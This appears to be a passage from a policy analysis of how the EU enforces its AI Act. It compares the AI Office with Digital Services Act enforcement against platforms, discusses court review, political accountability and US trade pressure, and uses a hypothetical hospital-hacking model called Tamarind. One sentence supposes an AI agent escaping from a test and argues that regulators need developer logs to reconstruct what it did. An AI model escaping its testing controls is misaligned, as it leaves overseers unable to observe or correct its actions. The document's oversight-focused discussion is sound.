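*Everything under control?* (2010) defended the doctrine as well founded in principle. It considered delegating wide discretion clearly unlawful, but argued that a flexible combination of legal restraints could allow more delegation. The 2014 short-selling judgment largely fits that view.

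Two scholars whom Simoncini discusses criticised the lower EU court for being too lenient in the Banco Popular cases. Merijn Chamon objected to its reliance on the Commission's participation in the SRB's work. The High Authority had also sent an observer with a veto to the scrap agencies' meetings, but the Court of Justice still held that delegation unlawful. Filipe Brito Bastos criticised the lower court for letting the Commission refer to the SRB's reasons instead of giving its own, because nobody could then tell whether the Commission had made its own judgment or just approved the agency's.

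On appeal, the Court of Justice put more weight on the Commission's power to change the plan, which answers much of Chamon's objection. It dealt less convincingly with the problem of reasons, treating the Commission as having adopted the SRB's reasons and requiring it to defend them in court. That settles who is legally responsible, but not whether anyone at the Commission considered the sale carefully before endorsing it in less than an hour. If the Commission ever endorses an AI agency's recalls, the law should require it to give its own reasons, at least on the balance between safety and disruption.

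Recent cases make it hard to argue that Meroni is outdated. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest regular formation, relied on the doctrine in 2024 and tested the SRB's powers against it again in December 2025. The doctrine has become more flexible since 1958, but the Court hasn't steadily given agencies more freedom. Simoncini, who wrote before the ABLV judgment, saw two competing models. The short-selling case let an agency act alone within set conditions, while the Banco Popular case required the Commission to share the decision. She expected the choice between them to depend on how much discretion the power involved. The ABLV judgment supports her, because the Court let the agency from the Banco Popular case decide alone when its task was narrower and its decision imposed nothing.

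## Using the supervision of very large platforms as a guide

Parliament and the Council had chosen the Commission over a separate agency once before, in the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. The DSA's system for supervising the largest online platforms and search engines closely resembles the AI Act's system for models. The Commission opened its first DSA case in December 2023, so almost three years of decisions and several court judgments show how such a system works.

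### Who supervises the platforms

The Commission designates a service as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Extra duties begin four months after designation. The company must assess the systemic risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay an independent auditor to check its work. Systemic risks under the DSA include the spread of illegal products and harm to elections or children.

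The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) contained 28 services on 6 November 2026. One is ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a search engine on 31 August. The Commission therefore supervises OpenAI under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* explains that only the Commission can enforce the DSA's extra duties for very large platforms. The Commission shares responsibility for the DSA's general duties with the country where the company has its EU base. That country's regulator can act until the Commission opens a case. National regulators supervise smaller platforms on their own, led in each country by a Digital Services Coordinator.

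Ireland is the base for 17 of the 28 services, so without central supervision its regulator would be responsible for most of the largest platforms. The AI Act could have had the same problem, because developers outside the EU can choose where to appoint their representative.

National enforcement of the DSA also started slowly. Countries were supposed to appoint their coordinators by 17 February 2024, but in November Car (2024) described national enforcement as still very limited. The Commission had begun legal action against several governments over the delay.

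The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission chairs this board but has no vote, whereas a national representative chairs the AI Board. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies how platforms' algorithms work and helps the Commission with investigations. Its staff work for the Commission, so they resemble the AI Office's technical staff more than the independent scientific panel.

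### The two laws step by step

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules for models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 45 million monthly users, then designation | 10²⁵ operations, or designation |
| Information request | Simple request, or a decision that requires an answer | No clear distinction between the two |
| Inspection | Visits to premises and interviews | Technical access to the model |
| Commitments | Open to any very large platform under investigation | Open only to providers of systemic-risk models |
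| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for continued refusal | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day | Mentioned, but no clear power to impose it |
| Role of the board | Opinion on the company's plan to end a breach | Consultation before an evaluation |
| Outside expertise | Vetted researchers with access to data | Expert panel with the power to send alerts |

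The AI Act has the stricter trigger, because a model's extra duties begin when it passes the compute threshold, while a platform's begin only after the Commission designates it. But platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, which lets the Commission and the public see which ones are close to the limit, and there is no such rule for training compute.

The difference in maximum fines may matter less than it seems. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion under the DSA and €600 million under the AI Act. Both figures exceed the largest DSA fine so far. For giving false information, the AI Act's maximum is higher, at 3% of turnover compared with 1% under the DSA.

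The DSA gives its board a useful role after a decision. A company that has broken the special duties must submit an action plan. According to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*, the board then has one month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide. This lets governments influence the remedy without delaying the fine. The AI Act has no such procedure, but the Commission could ask the AI Board for an opinion before settling on measures or accepting commitments.

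The two laws also use outside experts differently. Under the DSA, academics can apply to a national coordinator for vetted status if they are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The coordinator can then require a platform to give them the data they need to study systemic risks. The academics can publish their findings, but the Commission doesn't have to respond. The AI Act's panel can force the Commission to respond to an alert, but it cannot obtain a developer's data on its own.

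The scientific panel would be more useful if someone other than the AI Office could approve its requests for documents, as Digital Services Coordinators do for researchers. An independent official could do this without helping to decide whether to investigate.

### Crises and fees

Article 36 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets the Commission act, on the board's recommendation, when extraordinary events seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a large part of it. The Commission can require one or more very large platforms to assess whether they are contributing to the threat, take measures and report back. The companies choose the measures. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more if the board again recommends it.

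The AI Act has no comparable crisis mechanism. The Commission can take urgent action against a particular model, but it has no procedure for making several developers respond to a common threat. If criminals were using Tamarind and four competing models to attack hospitals, such a mechanism would let the Commission order all five developers to look for the attackers and block them, without first establishing that any developer had broken the law.

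The DSA board's recommendation is a real check on the Commission, unlike most of the AI Board's rights, but waiting for it could delay action. For AI, a better rule would let the Commission act alone for a few days, then require the AI Board's support to continue. The DSA's version is largely untested, as the Commission's enforcement list to 6 November 2026 contains no crisis decision.

The AI Act also lacks a general supervisory fee, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the normal budget. Under the DSA, very large platforms pay up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income for the Commission's supervision. Euronews reported fees of about €58 million and 51 new staff for DSA work in 2024.

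A fee for AI developers could be small. If 100 extra evaluators cost €150,000 each per year, the total would be €15 million a year, or €1.5 million each for ten leading developers. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to introduce the fee, and they shouldn't copy the DSA's cap, because that cap depends on profit and a developer with billions in revenue could pay nothing if it made a loss.

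### The enforcement record

By 6 November 2026, the Commission's list showed 16 sets of formal proceedings against 12 providers, counting joint cases against Facebook and Instagram once. These are the main final decisions:

| Case | Opened | Decision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos | 22 April 2024 | Commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, first part | 14 March 2024 | Commitments, 18 June 2025 | 15 months |
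| TikTok's advertising archive | 19 February 2024 | Commitments, 5 December 2025 | 21½ months |
| X | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | 23½ months |
| Temu | 31 October 2024 | €200 million fine, 28 May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, second part | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 28 months |

The European Commission has also accepted commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*). It probably did so after 6 November, because the list updated that day doesn't include the settlement. Meta's other cases have been slower. The Commission opened two sets of proceedings in spring 2024, and the list shows preliminary findings but no fine.

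X was the first company to receive a non-compliance decision. The Commission found that its paid blue checkmarks misled users about whether X had verified an account, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it restricted researchers' access to public data. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission addressed the decision to X, two parent companies and Elon Musk personally. The Commission borrowed this approach from competition law, and the AI Office could do the same if a developer tried to limit a fine by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

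X announced on 20 February 2026 that it had challenged the fine in court, according to Proto Thema's *To Χ ασκεί έφεση κατά του προστίμου των 120 εκατομμυρίων ευρώ*. The Commission was still defending the fine in September, when the United States asked to intervene on X's side, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). Work on the breaches themselves continued during the appeal, and the Commission accepted X's action plan in July.

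AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said it was considering its options (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). Temu's case continued after its fine. The Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October, then issued new preliminary findings. The May decision had concerned how Temu assessed risks, while the new findings concern its failure to reduce them (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*).

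#### Why the cases take so long

The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) attributed the slow pace partly to the law's complexity and also considered the role of geopolitics. Gathering the initial evidence seems to explain only part of the delay, since the Commission took about 17 months to move from preliminary findings to a fine for X, 13 for AliExpress and 10 for Temu. The DSA sets no deadline for this stage.

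The same pace would be too slow for AI enforcement. If the Commission opened fine proceedings against a model developer in January 2027 and took between 19 and 28 months, it would issue the fine between August 2028 and May 2029. The developer would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. A fine could still deter the next breach, but it would do little to reduce the danger that prompted the case.

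The TikTok Lite case is a better precedent. When the Commission opened the case, it also said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and later promised to withdraw them permanently. The threat was credible because the DSA expressly allows interim measures. Parliament and the Council should write the same power into the AI Act itself, so that developers find it harder to contest its legal basis.

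The X and Temu cases also show the value of deciding a case in parts. The Commission could fine X for clear transparency failures without first settling harder questions about illegal content. The AI Office could likewise act on a missing training-data summary or an incomplete incident report without deciding whether the whole model is safe.

### What the courts have decided

In September 2025, the General Court allowed the Commission to count all of the more than 83 million people who visited Zalando's site each month, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). The German fashion retailer had estimated that only around 30 million should count, because the DSA covers the products of outside sellers and not those Zalando sells itself. It based the estimate on the value of outside sellers' sales. The court ruled against Zalando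 because it couldn't show which visitors had seen the outside sellers' products.

The Court also rejected the argument that designation was unlawful because the Commission had never adopted a delegated act on how to count users. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports that companies are responsible for choosing a reliable method and that Zalando intended to appeal.

The AI Act should likewise make providers keep the records and bear the consequences if they can't separate their figures. A developer that can't separate two models' compute, for example, should have to count both. The judgment gives less support to designations based on the unweighted criteria in Annex XIII, because a company can estimate its number of users much more objectively than an "equivalent" impact.

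A later case shows how far this responsibility extends. Stripchat's owner, Technius, reduced its user count from about 62 million to 31 million by excluding people who had viewed only one page. The Commission replied that its data already excluded most of these visits, and the General Court upheld the designation on 14 October 2026. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Technius produced a corrected figure of 37 million after the decision, which was too late.

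The Court also found that ten working days was enough time for Technius to respond, since it should already have had the data. The AI Act sets the same minimum period before the Commission requests corrective measures. That should be enough if a developer only has to produce existing records, but it could be unfair if the developer has to run new safety tests to answer the Commission's case.

The Commission had already withdrawn Stripchat's designation in May 2025, before the judgment, because the platform's user numbers had been below the threshold for more than a year, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. A model's training compute never falls, so the AI Act needs a different exit rule, perhaps a review when a model is far behind the leading ones.

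In November 2025, the General Court ruled on Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act itself. Amazon argued that the extra duties on very large platforms violated its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights and its right to confidentiality, and that marketplaces didn't create the same risks as social networks. The court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's rights but found the interference justified and proportionate. It held that the legislature had discretion to set the threshold at 45 million users, as Éditions Francis Lefebvre's *Le Tribunal de l'UE valide les dispositions du DSA* explains.

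Amazon also argued that marketplaces couldn't pose "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they aren't part of an interconnected system. The Court replied that the DSA concerns risks to society, which can come from a single marketplace if enough people use it. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) argues that the Court's reply rejects only one comparison with financial law. The DSA and financial law both still place heavier duties on the largest companies and require them to assess risks before harm occurs.

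The Amazon judgment is encouraging for the AI Act's compute threshold, since it suggests that a court can uphold a simple numerical threshold even if it sometimes covers a fairly harmless service. But the threshold has to stay reasonable. If ordinary models routinely exceed 10²⁵ operations, developers will find it easier to argue that it no longer identifies unusual risk. The judgment also doesn't settle whether wide use alone is enough to designate a model.

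In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won their cases over the supervisory fee for 2023. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions. According to the Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*, the General Court called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee and held that it belonged in a delegated act. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission could add the method to its existing delegated act on fees.

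The Court annulled the decisions but kept their effects temporarily so that the Commission could correct the procedure, which meant the companies still had to pay. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that the Commission has up to 12 months from when the judgments become final, while the Law Society Gazette says the period starts on the day of the judgments.

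The DSA requires a delegated act for the fee method but only permits one for designation, which is why the Commission needed one in the fee judgments but not in Zalando. The AI Act likewise permits the Commission to refine its designation criteria by delegated act, so the AI Office can probably assess models case by case without one. It would take a greater risk if it invented a general scoring formula and applied it to every model through individual decisions.

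The choice of legal act matters even more for emergency bans. A court can leave a fee in place while the Commission corrects the legal act behind it, and the company loses little. A developer whose model was off the market for months could not win back its customers so easily.

### What outsiders can see

The Commission collected some of its best evidence against platforms without needing permission. In the Temu case, an independent testing organisation bought products as an ordinary customer would. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and some baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission's own tests of AliExpress found illegal products that the site had recommended or advertised before removing them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*. Alaphilippe (2026)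 writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that civil society groups supplied several packages of evidence for the X decision.

The AI Office can use the same approach for models that are already on sale. Its evaluators could buy access to Tamarind and test it on hospital software without telling the developer. This would also help them detect whether the developer had given them a version for the official evaluation that was safer than the one customers use.

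Outside inspection works much less well for what happens before release, such as how a developer protects its model's weights. A company might also use a powerful model only internally. Even after release, most conversations are private, and a model can answer the same question differently on another day, whereas a dangerous toy that an inspector buys on Temu stays dangerous.

Even with platforms, the Commission sometimes needed evidence from inside the company. It calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a blue checkmark, which an outsider could hardly have measured. In the Temu case, it compared the tests with the company's own risk assessments. It will need such evidence much more often for AI models.

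The DSA's investigation powers would therefore be more useful in the AI Act than its outside tests. In December 2024 the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve information related to the Romanian elections, and gave X a similar order the following month. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act don't mention such orders. If an AI agent escapes from a test, the developer's logs may be the only full record of what it did. So the AI Office should be able to stop the developer from deleting those logs while it decides whether to investigate.

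Annual independent audits would help too, because auditors can look at security and testing before anything goes wrong. The DSA makes platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The AI Office could instead choose the auditors for AI developers and have the developers pay for the audits.

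## Holding the AI Office to account

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so a company that wants to go to court has to sue the Commission rather than the Office, and a commissioner answers Parliament's questions about the Office. This makes it clear who is responsible. But Parliament can't vote the Office out, and a mistake over one AI model will rarely decide whether the Commission stays in power, because the Commission also answers for farm subsidies, mergers and trade policy.

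### Questions, letters and hearings

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can put written questions to the Commission, which the EU treaties oblige it to answer. Under Parliament's rules, the Commission has three weeks to answer a priority question and six weeks to answer any other. An MEP could ask how many qualified alerts the AI Office has closed, a figure the Office doesn't have to publish. The Commission would find it hard to refuse a total, but it could withhold details of an open case by citing Article 78, which protects trade secrets and the effectiveness of investigations.

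Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees also have a joint working group on the Act. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, presented the Omnibus proposal to the group on 4 February 2026 and discussed it with members, according to the European Parliament. The group reported to committee every month from January to May 2025, while experts were drafting the code of practice for models, but only three times from September 2025 to February 2026. This all happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the group has yet to show how closely it will follow individual cases.

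MEPs have also used public letters, as in March 2025, when negotiators of the Act complained to Virkkunen that a draft of the code made it "entirely voluntary" for providers to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025)). Agence Europe counted seven MEPs behind the letter, all of whom had led work on the Act for Parliament or their political group. The final code requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but these are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The MEPs got part of what they wanted, though many civil-society groups had made the same demand.

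If the AI Office failed badly, a quarter of MEPs (180 of 720) could ask Parliament to set up a committee of inquiry. Such a committee can investigate maladministration and embarrass the Commission, but it can't make the Commission open a case.

### Money, complaints and censure

Parliament and the Council have more direct influence over the AI Office's size. Soares reported that the 38 extra posts the Commission wanted for the Office depended on the 2027 EU budget, which Parliament and the Council adopt together. MEPs unhappy with weak enforcement would gain little by refusing the posts, but they could place part of the money in reserve until, for example, the Commission supplied a report on closed alerts.

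Parliament also decides each year whether to approve the Commission's past spending, using the European Court of Auditors' annual report. The auditors can examine results as well as accounts. In a 2024 report on AI investment, they found weak coordination between the Commission and member states. A similar audit of the AI Office could show whether it has enough people to test models, though the auditors can't overturn the Office's decisions.

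The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration, such as long delays, missing explanations or refusals to release documents. Anyone living in the EU can complain after trying to resolve the problem with the institution. The Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent legislative proposals, but the finding did not affect the validity of any law.

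Parliament has two powers to remove commissioners, but neither is much use against a poorly handled alert. Its strongest power is a motion of censure, which forces all 27 commissioners to resign if it passes. That requires two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least 361 MEPs. Three motions failed in 2025, none of them about AI; the first, in July, had 175 votes in favour and 360 against. Parliament can also ask the Commission's president to dismiss one commissioner, but the president may refuse.

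### The review in 2028

Under Article 112, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, the Commission must evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. It must examine whether the Office has enough power and whether to upgrade it or increase its resources. A report due a year later must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency, and another assessment in 2031 will cover the same question.

The Commission will be judging part of itself, which is an obvious weakness. It must take into account the findings of Parliament, the Council and the Board, so those bodies should have their own evidence ready before 2028. Under the Act, the Commission must publish the 2029 report but only has to submit the 2028 evaluation to Parliament and the Council. Parliament could ask the Commission to commit now to publishing both.

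The timing is also awkward. If fine proceedings open in early 2027 and move at the pace of the main platform cases, they may still be unfinished in August 2028. The report on a possible agency is due about two months after the 2029 European elections, so any proposal would probably fall to the next Commission.

### What a court can review

The General Court hears most cases against the Commission first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The EU treaties and the AI Act provide these routes:

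| Action | Who can bring it | Time limit | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment | A member state, Parliament or the Council; the company that received the decision; others only if it concerns them directly and individually | Two months, plus ten days | The court cancels the decision |
| Review of a fine | Normally the fined company | The same | The court cancels, reduces or increases the fine |
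| Failure to act | A member state or EU institution; others only if the missing act would have concerned them directly and individually | The Commission has two months to answer a formal request; the claimant then has two months to sue, plus ten days | The court declares the inaction unlawful |
| Damages | Anyone who suffered a loss | Five years from the harmful event | The court awards compensation |

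Judges don't normally replace the Commission's technical assessment with their own. In Tetra Laval (2005), the Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had some discretion over complex economic questions, but held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The Commission lost because its predictions about the market didn't meet that standard.

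The EU courts take a similar approach to scientific cases. In 2002 the lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for use in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The court held that an institution may disagree with its experts, but it needs reasons of at least the same scientific quality, and a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough. The Commission could therefore recall a model that the scientific panel considered safe, but it would have to respond to the panel's analysis.

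Procedure matters more when judges leave officials some discretion. In 1991 a Munich university won a dispute over import duty on an electron microscope partly because the expert group advising the Commission had not shown that it understood the relevant science. The AI Office should therefore keep a record of its evaluators' qualifications.

Courts review fines more fully. The Court of Justice held in 2011 that judges can't rely on the Commission's discretion to avoid examining a competition case in depth. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. After a close review of the economic evidence, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2024, 15 years after the original decision.

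National judges have a small role in cases about AI systems. If the AI Office needs their approval to force its way into a company's premises, they can check whether the force is excessive. They can't decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file.

### A provider contests a recall

Suppose that on 4 October 2027 the provider of Tamarind, the invented model that can break into hospital software, receives a request from the Commission to recall the model. The provider has until 14 December to sue. The Commission might argue that a court can't annul a "request" because it isn't a binding decision. That argument should fail, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

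Many start-ups that built products on Tamarind would also lose business, but they probably couldn't bring their own cases. Since a 1963 case about imported clementines, the Court has required anyone other than the addressee of a decision to show that it affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Being one of thousands of customers isn't enough. They could, however, ask to intervene in the provider's case to support it.

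Suing doesn't suspend the recall. The provider could ask the court's president for a suspension, but it would have to show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. The president would then weigh that harm against the danger to hospitals. In 1996 the Court refused to suspend a ban on British beef exports during the BSE crisis because public health outweighed the economic loss. The president would probably refuse Tamarind's provider too if the Commission had solid test results.

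Suppose evaluators broke into copies of hospital systems in 8 of 40 attempts. Judges would check whether the records supported the 20% success rate, whether the evaluators tested the version on sale and whether the Commission had dealt with the provider's contrary results. They would not repeat the tests or decide whether that rate was acceptable. The provider's best argument might be that the Commission's action was disproportionate, if blocking access to hacking tools would have protected hospitals just as well. The provider could also win if the Commission had denied it a proper hearing.

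Winning in court might not bring Tamarind back for good. The court can annul the recall but can't rewrite it, and the Commission could adopt a new one with better evidence or reasons. To get compensation, the provider would also have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual loss and a direct causal link between the two. In 2002 the courts annulled the Commission's ban on Schneider's merger with Legrand. Schneider claimed damages, but in 2009 the Court of Justice limited them to the cost of taking part in a repeated merger review.

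### A government objects to a closed alert

Suppose the AI Office closes the panel's alert about Tamarind in June 2027 without acting, and Portugal believes its hospitals are in danger. Portugal doesn't have to show that the decision concerns it individually, because the treaties allow member states to challenge any binding act. However, it is unclear whether closing the alert counts as a binding act.

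Portugal probably couldn't challenge the closure in court, because closing the alert leaves the provider's rights and duties unchanged and Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers. In 2005 the Court of Justice held that an Austrian mobile phone company couldn't challenge the Commission's refusal to act against Austria over its licence fees, because the refusal had no binding legal effect. Portugal's best reply would be that the closure is the final decision in a formal procedure that the 2025 implementing regulation requires the Office to conclude. If the court accepted this, it could annul the closure for a clear error or missing reasons, but the Office could close the alert again after correcting its mistake.

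An action for failure to act is more promising if the Office misses its deadline. Suppose the alert was complete on 3 May, so that the Office had to decide by 17 May. Portugal could send a formal request on 1 June, and the Commission would have to answer by 1 August. If it didn't, Portugal would have until 11 October to sue. Portugal would be entitled to a decision on the alert, but not to an investigation. The Commission could end the dispute before any judgment by closing the alert.

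Parliament could bring the same actions, and a lawsuit can have political effects even without a judgment. In October 2021 Parliament sued the Commission for failing to use a new law that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law. It dropped the case the next year, after the Commission began using the law against Hungary.

The scientific panel couldn't sue over its own alert, because it has no legal personality and isn't among the bodies with the right to sue, but Portugal could raise the closure at the AI Board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board agreed in November to elect its chair for two years, under rules that take effect with its next meeting, expected in March 2027. That should put the chair in a better position to press the Office for an explanation.

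### A citizens' group wants an investigation

A patients' association has even less chance of forcing the Commission to investigate Tamarind. Article 89 gives a right to complain about models only to companies that build on them. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, but that authority doesn't enforce model providers' duties. The association could still send its evidence through the AI Act complaints tool described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

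If the Commission ignored the complaint, an action for failure to act would almost certainly be inadmissible, because the association wants a decision addressed to the provider, not to itself. The 1963 test would also prevent the association from challenging a refusal. Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands failed that test in 1998 when they tried to challenge EU funding for power stations there, even though some of them lived nearby.

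The association could complain to the Ombudsman if the Commission took months to reply or gave no explanation. It could also request documents about Tamarind and sue if the Commission refused, because the refusal would be addressed to the association itself. In May 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give The New York Times access to text messages between the Commission's president and Pfizer's chief executive. But EU law on access to documents protects ongoing investigations, so the association would have a better chance of getting the file after the case closed.

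A consumer organisation might bypass the Commission by suing a provider in a national court. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce through collective actions, and the amended Article 113 applies this from 27 July 2026. The provider would object that Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. The organisation could reply that Article 110 covers the whole Act and that Article 88 only divides work among public authorities. It would also have to show harm to people as consumers, which is easier to show for users of a misleading chatbot than for patients of a hacked hospital.

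The courts offer strong protection against a recall or fine but very little against a decision to do nothing. Political control therefore matters most when the Commission fails to act, which is also when outsiders have the least information. For AI systems, Article 75d requires the AI Office to publish binding commitments and non-compliance decisions, including any penalties, but Articles 93 and 101 contain no such duty for models.

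### Pressure from Washington and from campaigners

The Commission negotiates trade for all 27 member states and enforces the AI Act against companies that are mostly American. The United States could therefore use trade pressure to influence enforcement, as it showed in July 2026 over other EU technology laws. On 21 July, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted an investigation of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant platforms. On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restrictions on app developers.

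US President Donald Trump responded on 24 July by threatening tariffs and an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had already called the EU's enforcement a risk to transatlantic trade, according to Geo News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). A new investigation would take months, but Trump could revive an older one into European taxes on digital services, according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*.

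On 25 November the US proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, which could rise to 20% if it judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory (National Law Review, *Tariff-ied!*, 2026). The proposal resulted from an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, not from the digital fines. The Commission rejected the accusation of excess capacity and insisted on the 15% ceiling in its 2025 trade deal with the US (Frankl, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic new questions about their safety incidents.

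The Commission also needs American support for the global AI agreement it wants. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the Commission renewed its push after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. Virkkunen, who is responsible for enforcement, is pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

It is hard to tell whether any of this has softened AI enforcement. Trump's threat didn't stop the AI Office from sending its first information requests a month later, but requesting information carries little risk for the Commission. A large fine or a recall against an American developer would be a much better test, and the Commission had announced neither by early December. Earlier platform cases also moved slowly, so political pressure may not be the reason.

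There is some evidence that trade concerns can delay a decision. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly held back a fine against Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

Researchers and civil-society groups, by contrast, wrote to the Commission before enforcement began, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. The European Data Protection Board and the EU's fundamental rights agency have also called for strong enforcement, according to Wilson Sonsini.

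According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs also supported what appears to be the same letter. Bengio sits on the scientific panel. A company fined after an alert he had supported might well quote the letter in court, although a general call for enforcement doesn't prove bias against any provider.

In November another group of organisations and MEPs appealed to the EU's heads of state and government in the European Council. Uuk reports that they wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what providers declare about computing power and test results. National leaders can't order any of these steps in a particular case, but their governments can support a larger budget for the AI Office.

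### Political control or insulation?

The best argument for political control is that someone has to answer for the wider consequences of enforcement. Recalling a model could disrupt thousands of businesses, and American retaliation for a fine could hurt carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI. Commissioners can consider these effects together, and Parliament can question them about the result. An independent regulator could impose a fine without having to deal with any tariffs that followed.

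But if threats work, a foreign government can obtain lighter treatment for its companies regardless of the evidence. A developer from a small country would face full enforcement, while one backed by a powerful government might not. The courts would offer little help. A provider could challenge a fine imposed in retaliation for tariffs as a misuse of power, but that is hard to prove. If the Commission dropped a case in return for lower tariffs, the provider would have no reason to sue, and almost nobody else could.

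The early stages of a case probably need the most insulation from political pressure. AI Office staff should decide whether to request information or evaluate a model without considering the effect on trade talks, because neither step takes a product off the market. Commissioners should still decide on recalls and large fines, but they should disclose any contact from a foreign government about an open case.

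Publishing the AI Office's recommendation in each case would also make political interference easier to spot, but a provider could use any doubts among the staff to challenge the commissioners' decision in court. The Commission could reduce that risk by publishing the recommendation only after the final decision and responding to its main points. Judges would expect such a response anyway if the disagreement concerned technical evidence.

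## Borrowing from the arrangement for an international AI agency

The Commission enforces the AI Act only against companies, but it still has to take foreign governments into account. Those governments would be members of an international AI agency. They would choose its head, fund it and vote on its decisions, and some might be running the projects it was supposed to inspect.

Anyone designing such an agency has to decide which judgments belong to its staff, which to independent experts and which to states. Suppose a country seems to be training a larger model than a treaty allows. Staff inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, because that takes access, equipment and time. Whether the model would be dangerous is a scientific question, and outside experts may know more about it than the staff. Cutting off the country's supply of chips is a political decision, and states would have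 to make it because only they can control exports. These judgments overlap, as the EU courts found in cases about failing banks, but a treaty still has to specify who makes each one.

### Findings and decisions in two older agencies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its statute, inspectors on the agency's staff report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of representatives of 35 governments, decides whether a breach has occurred and calls on the country to correct it. It must also report the breach to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and it can cut off the agency's assistance to the country.

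On paper, the IAEA's process for handling non-compliance is close to automatic. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the statute uses the word "shall" for each step. But the statute sets no deadlines, and according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the IAEA's Board can take its later steps together or one after another. Formal findings are also rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

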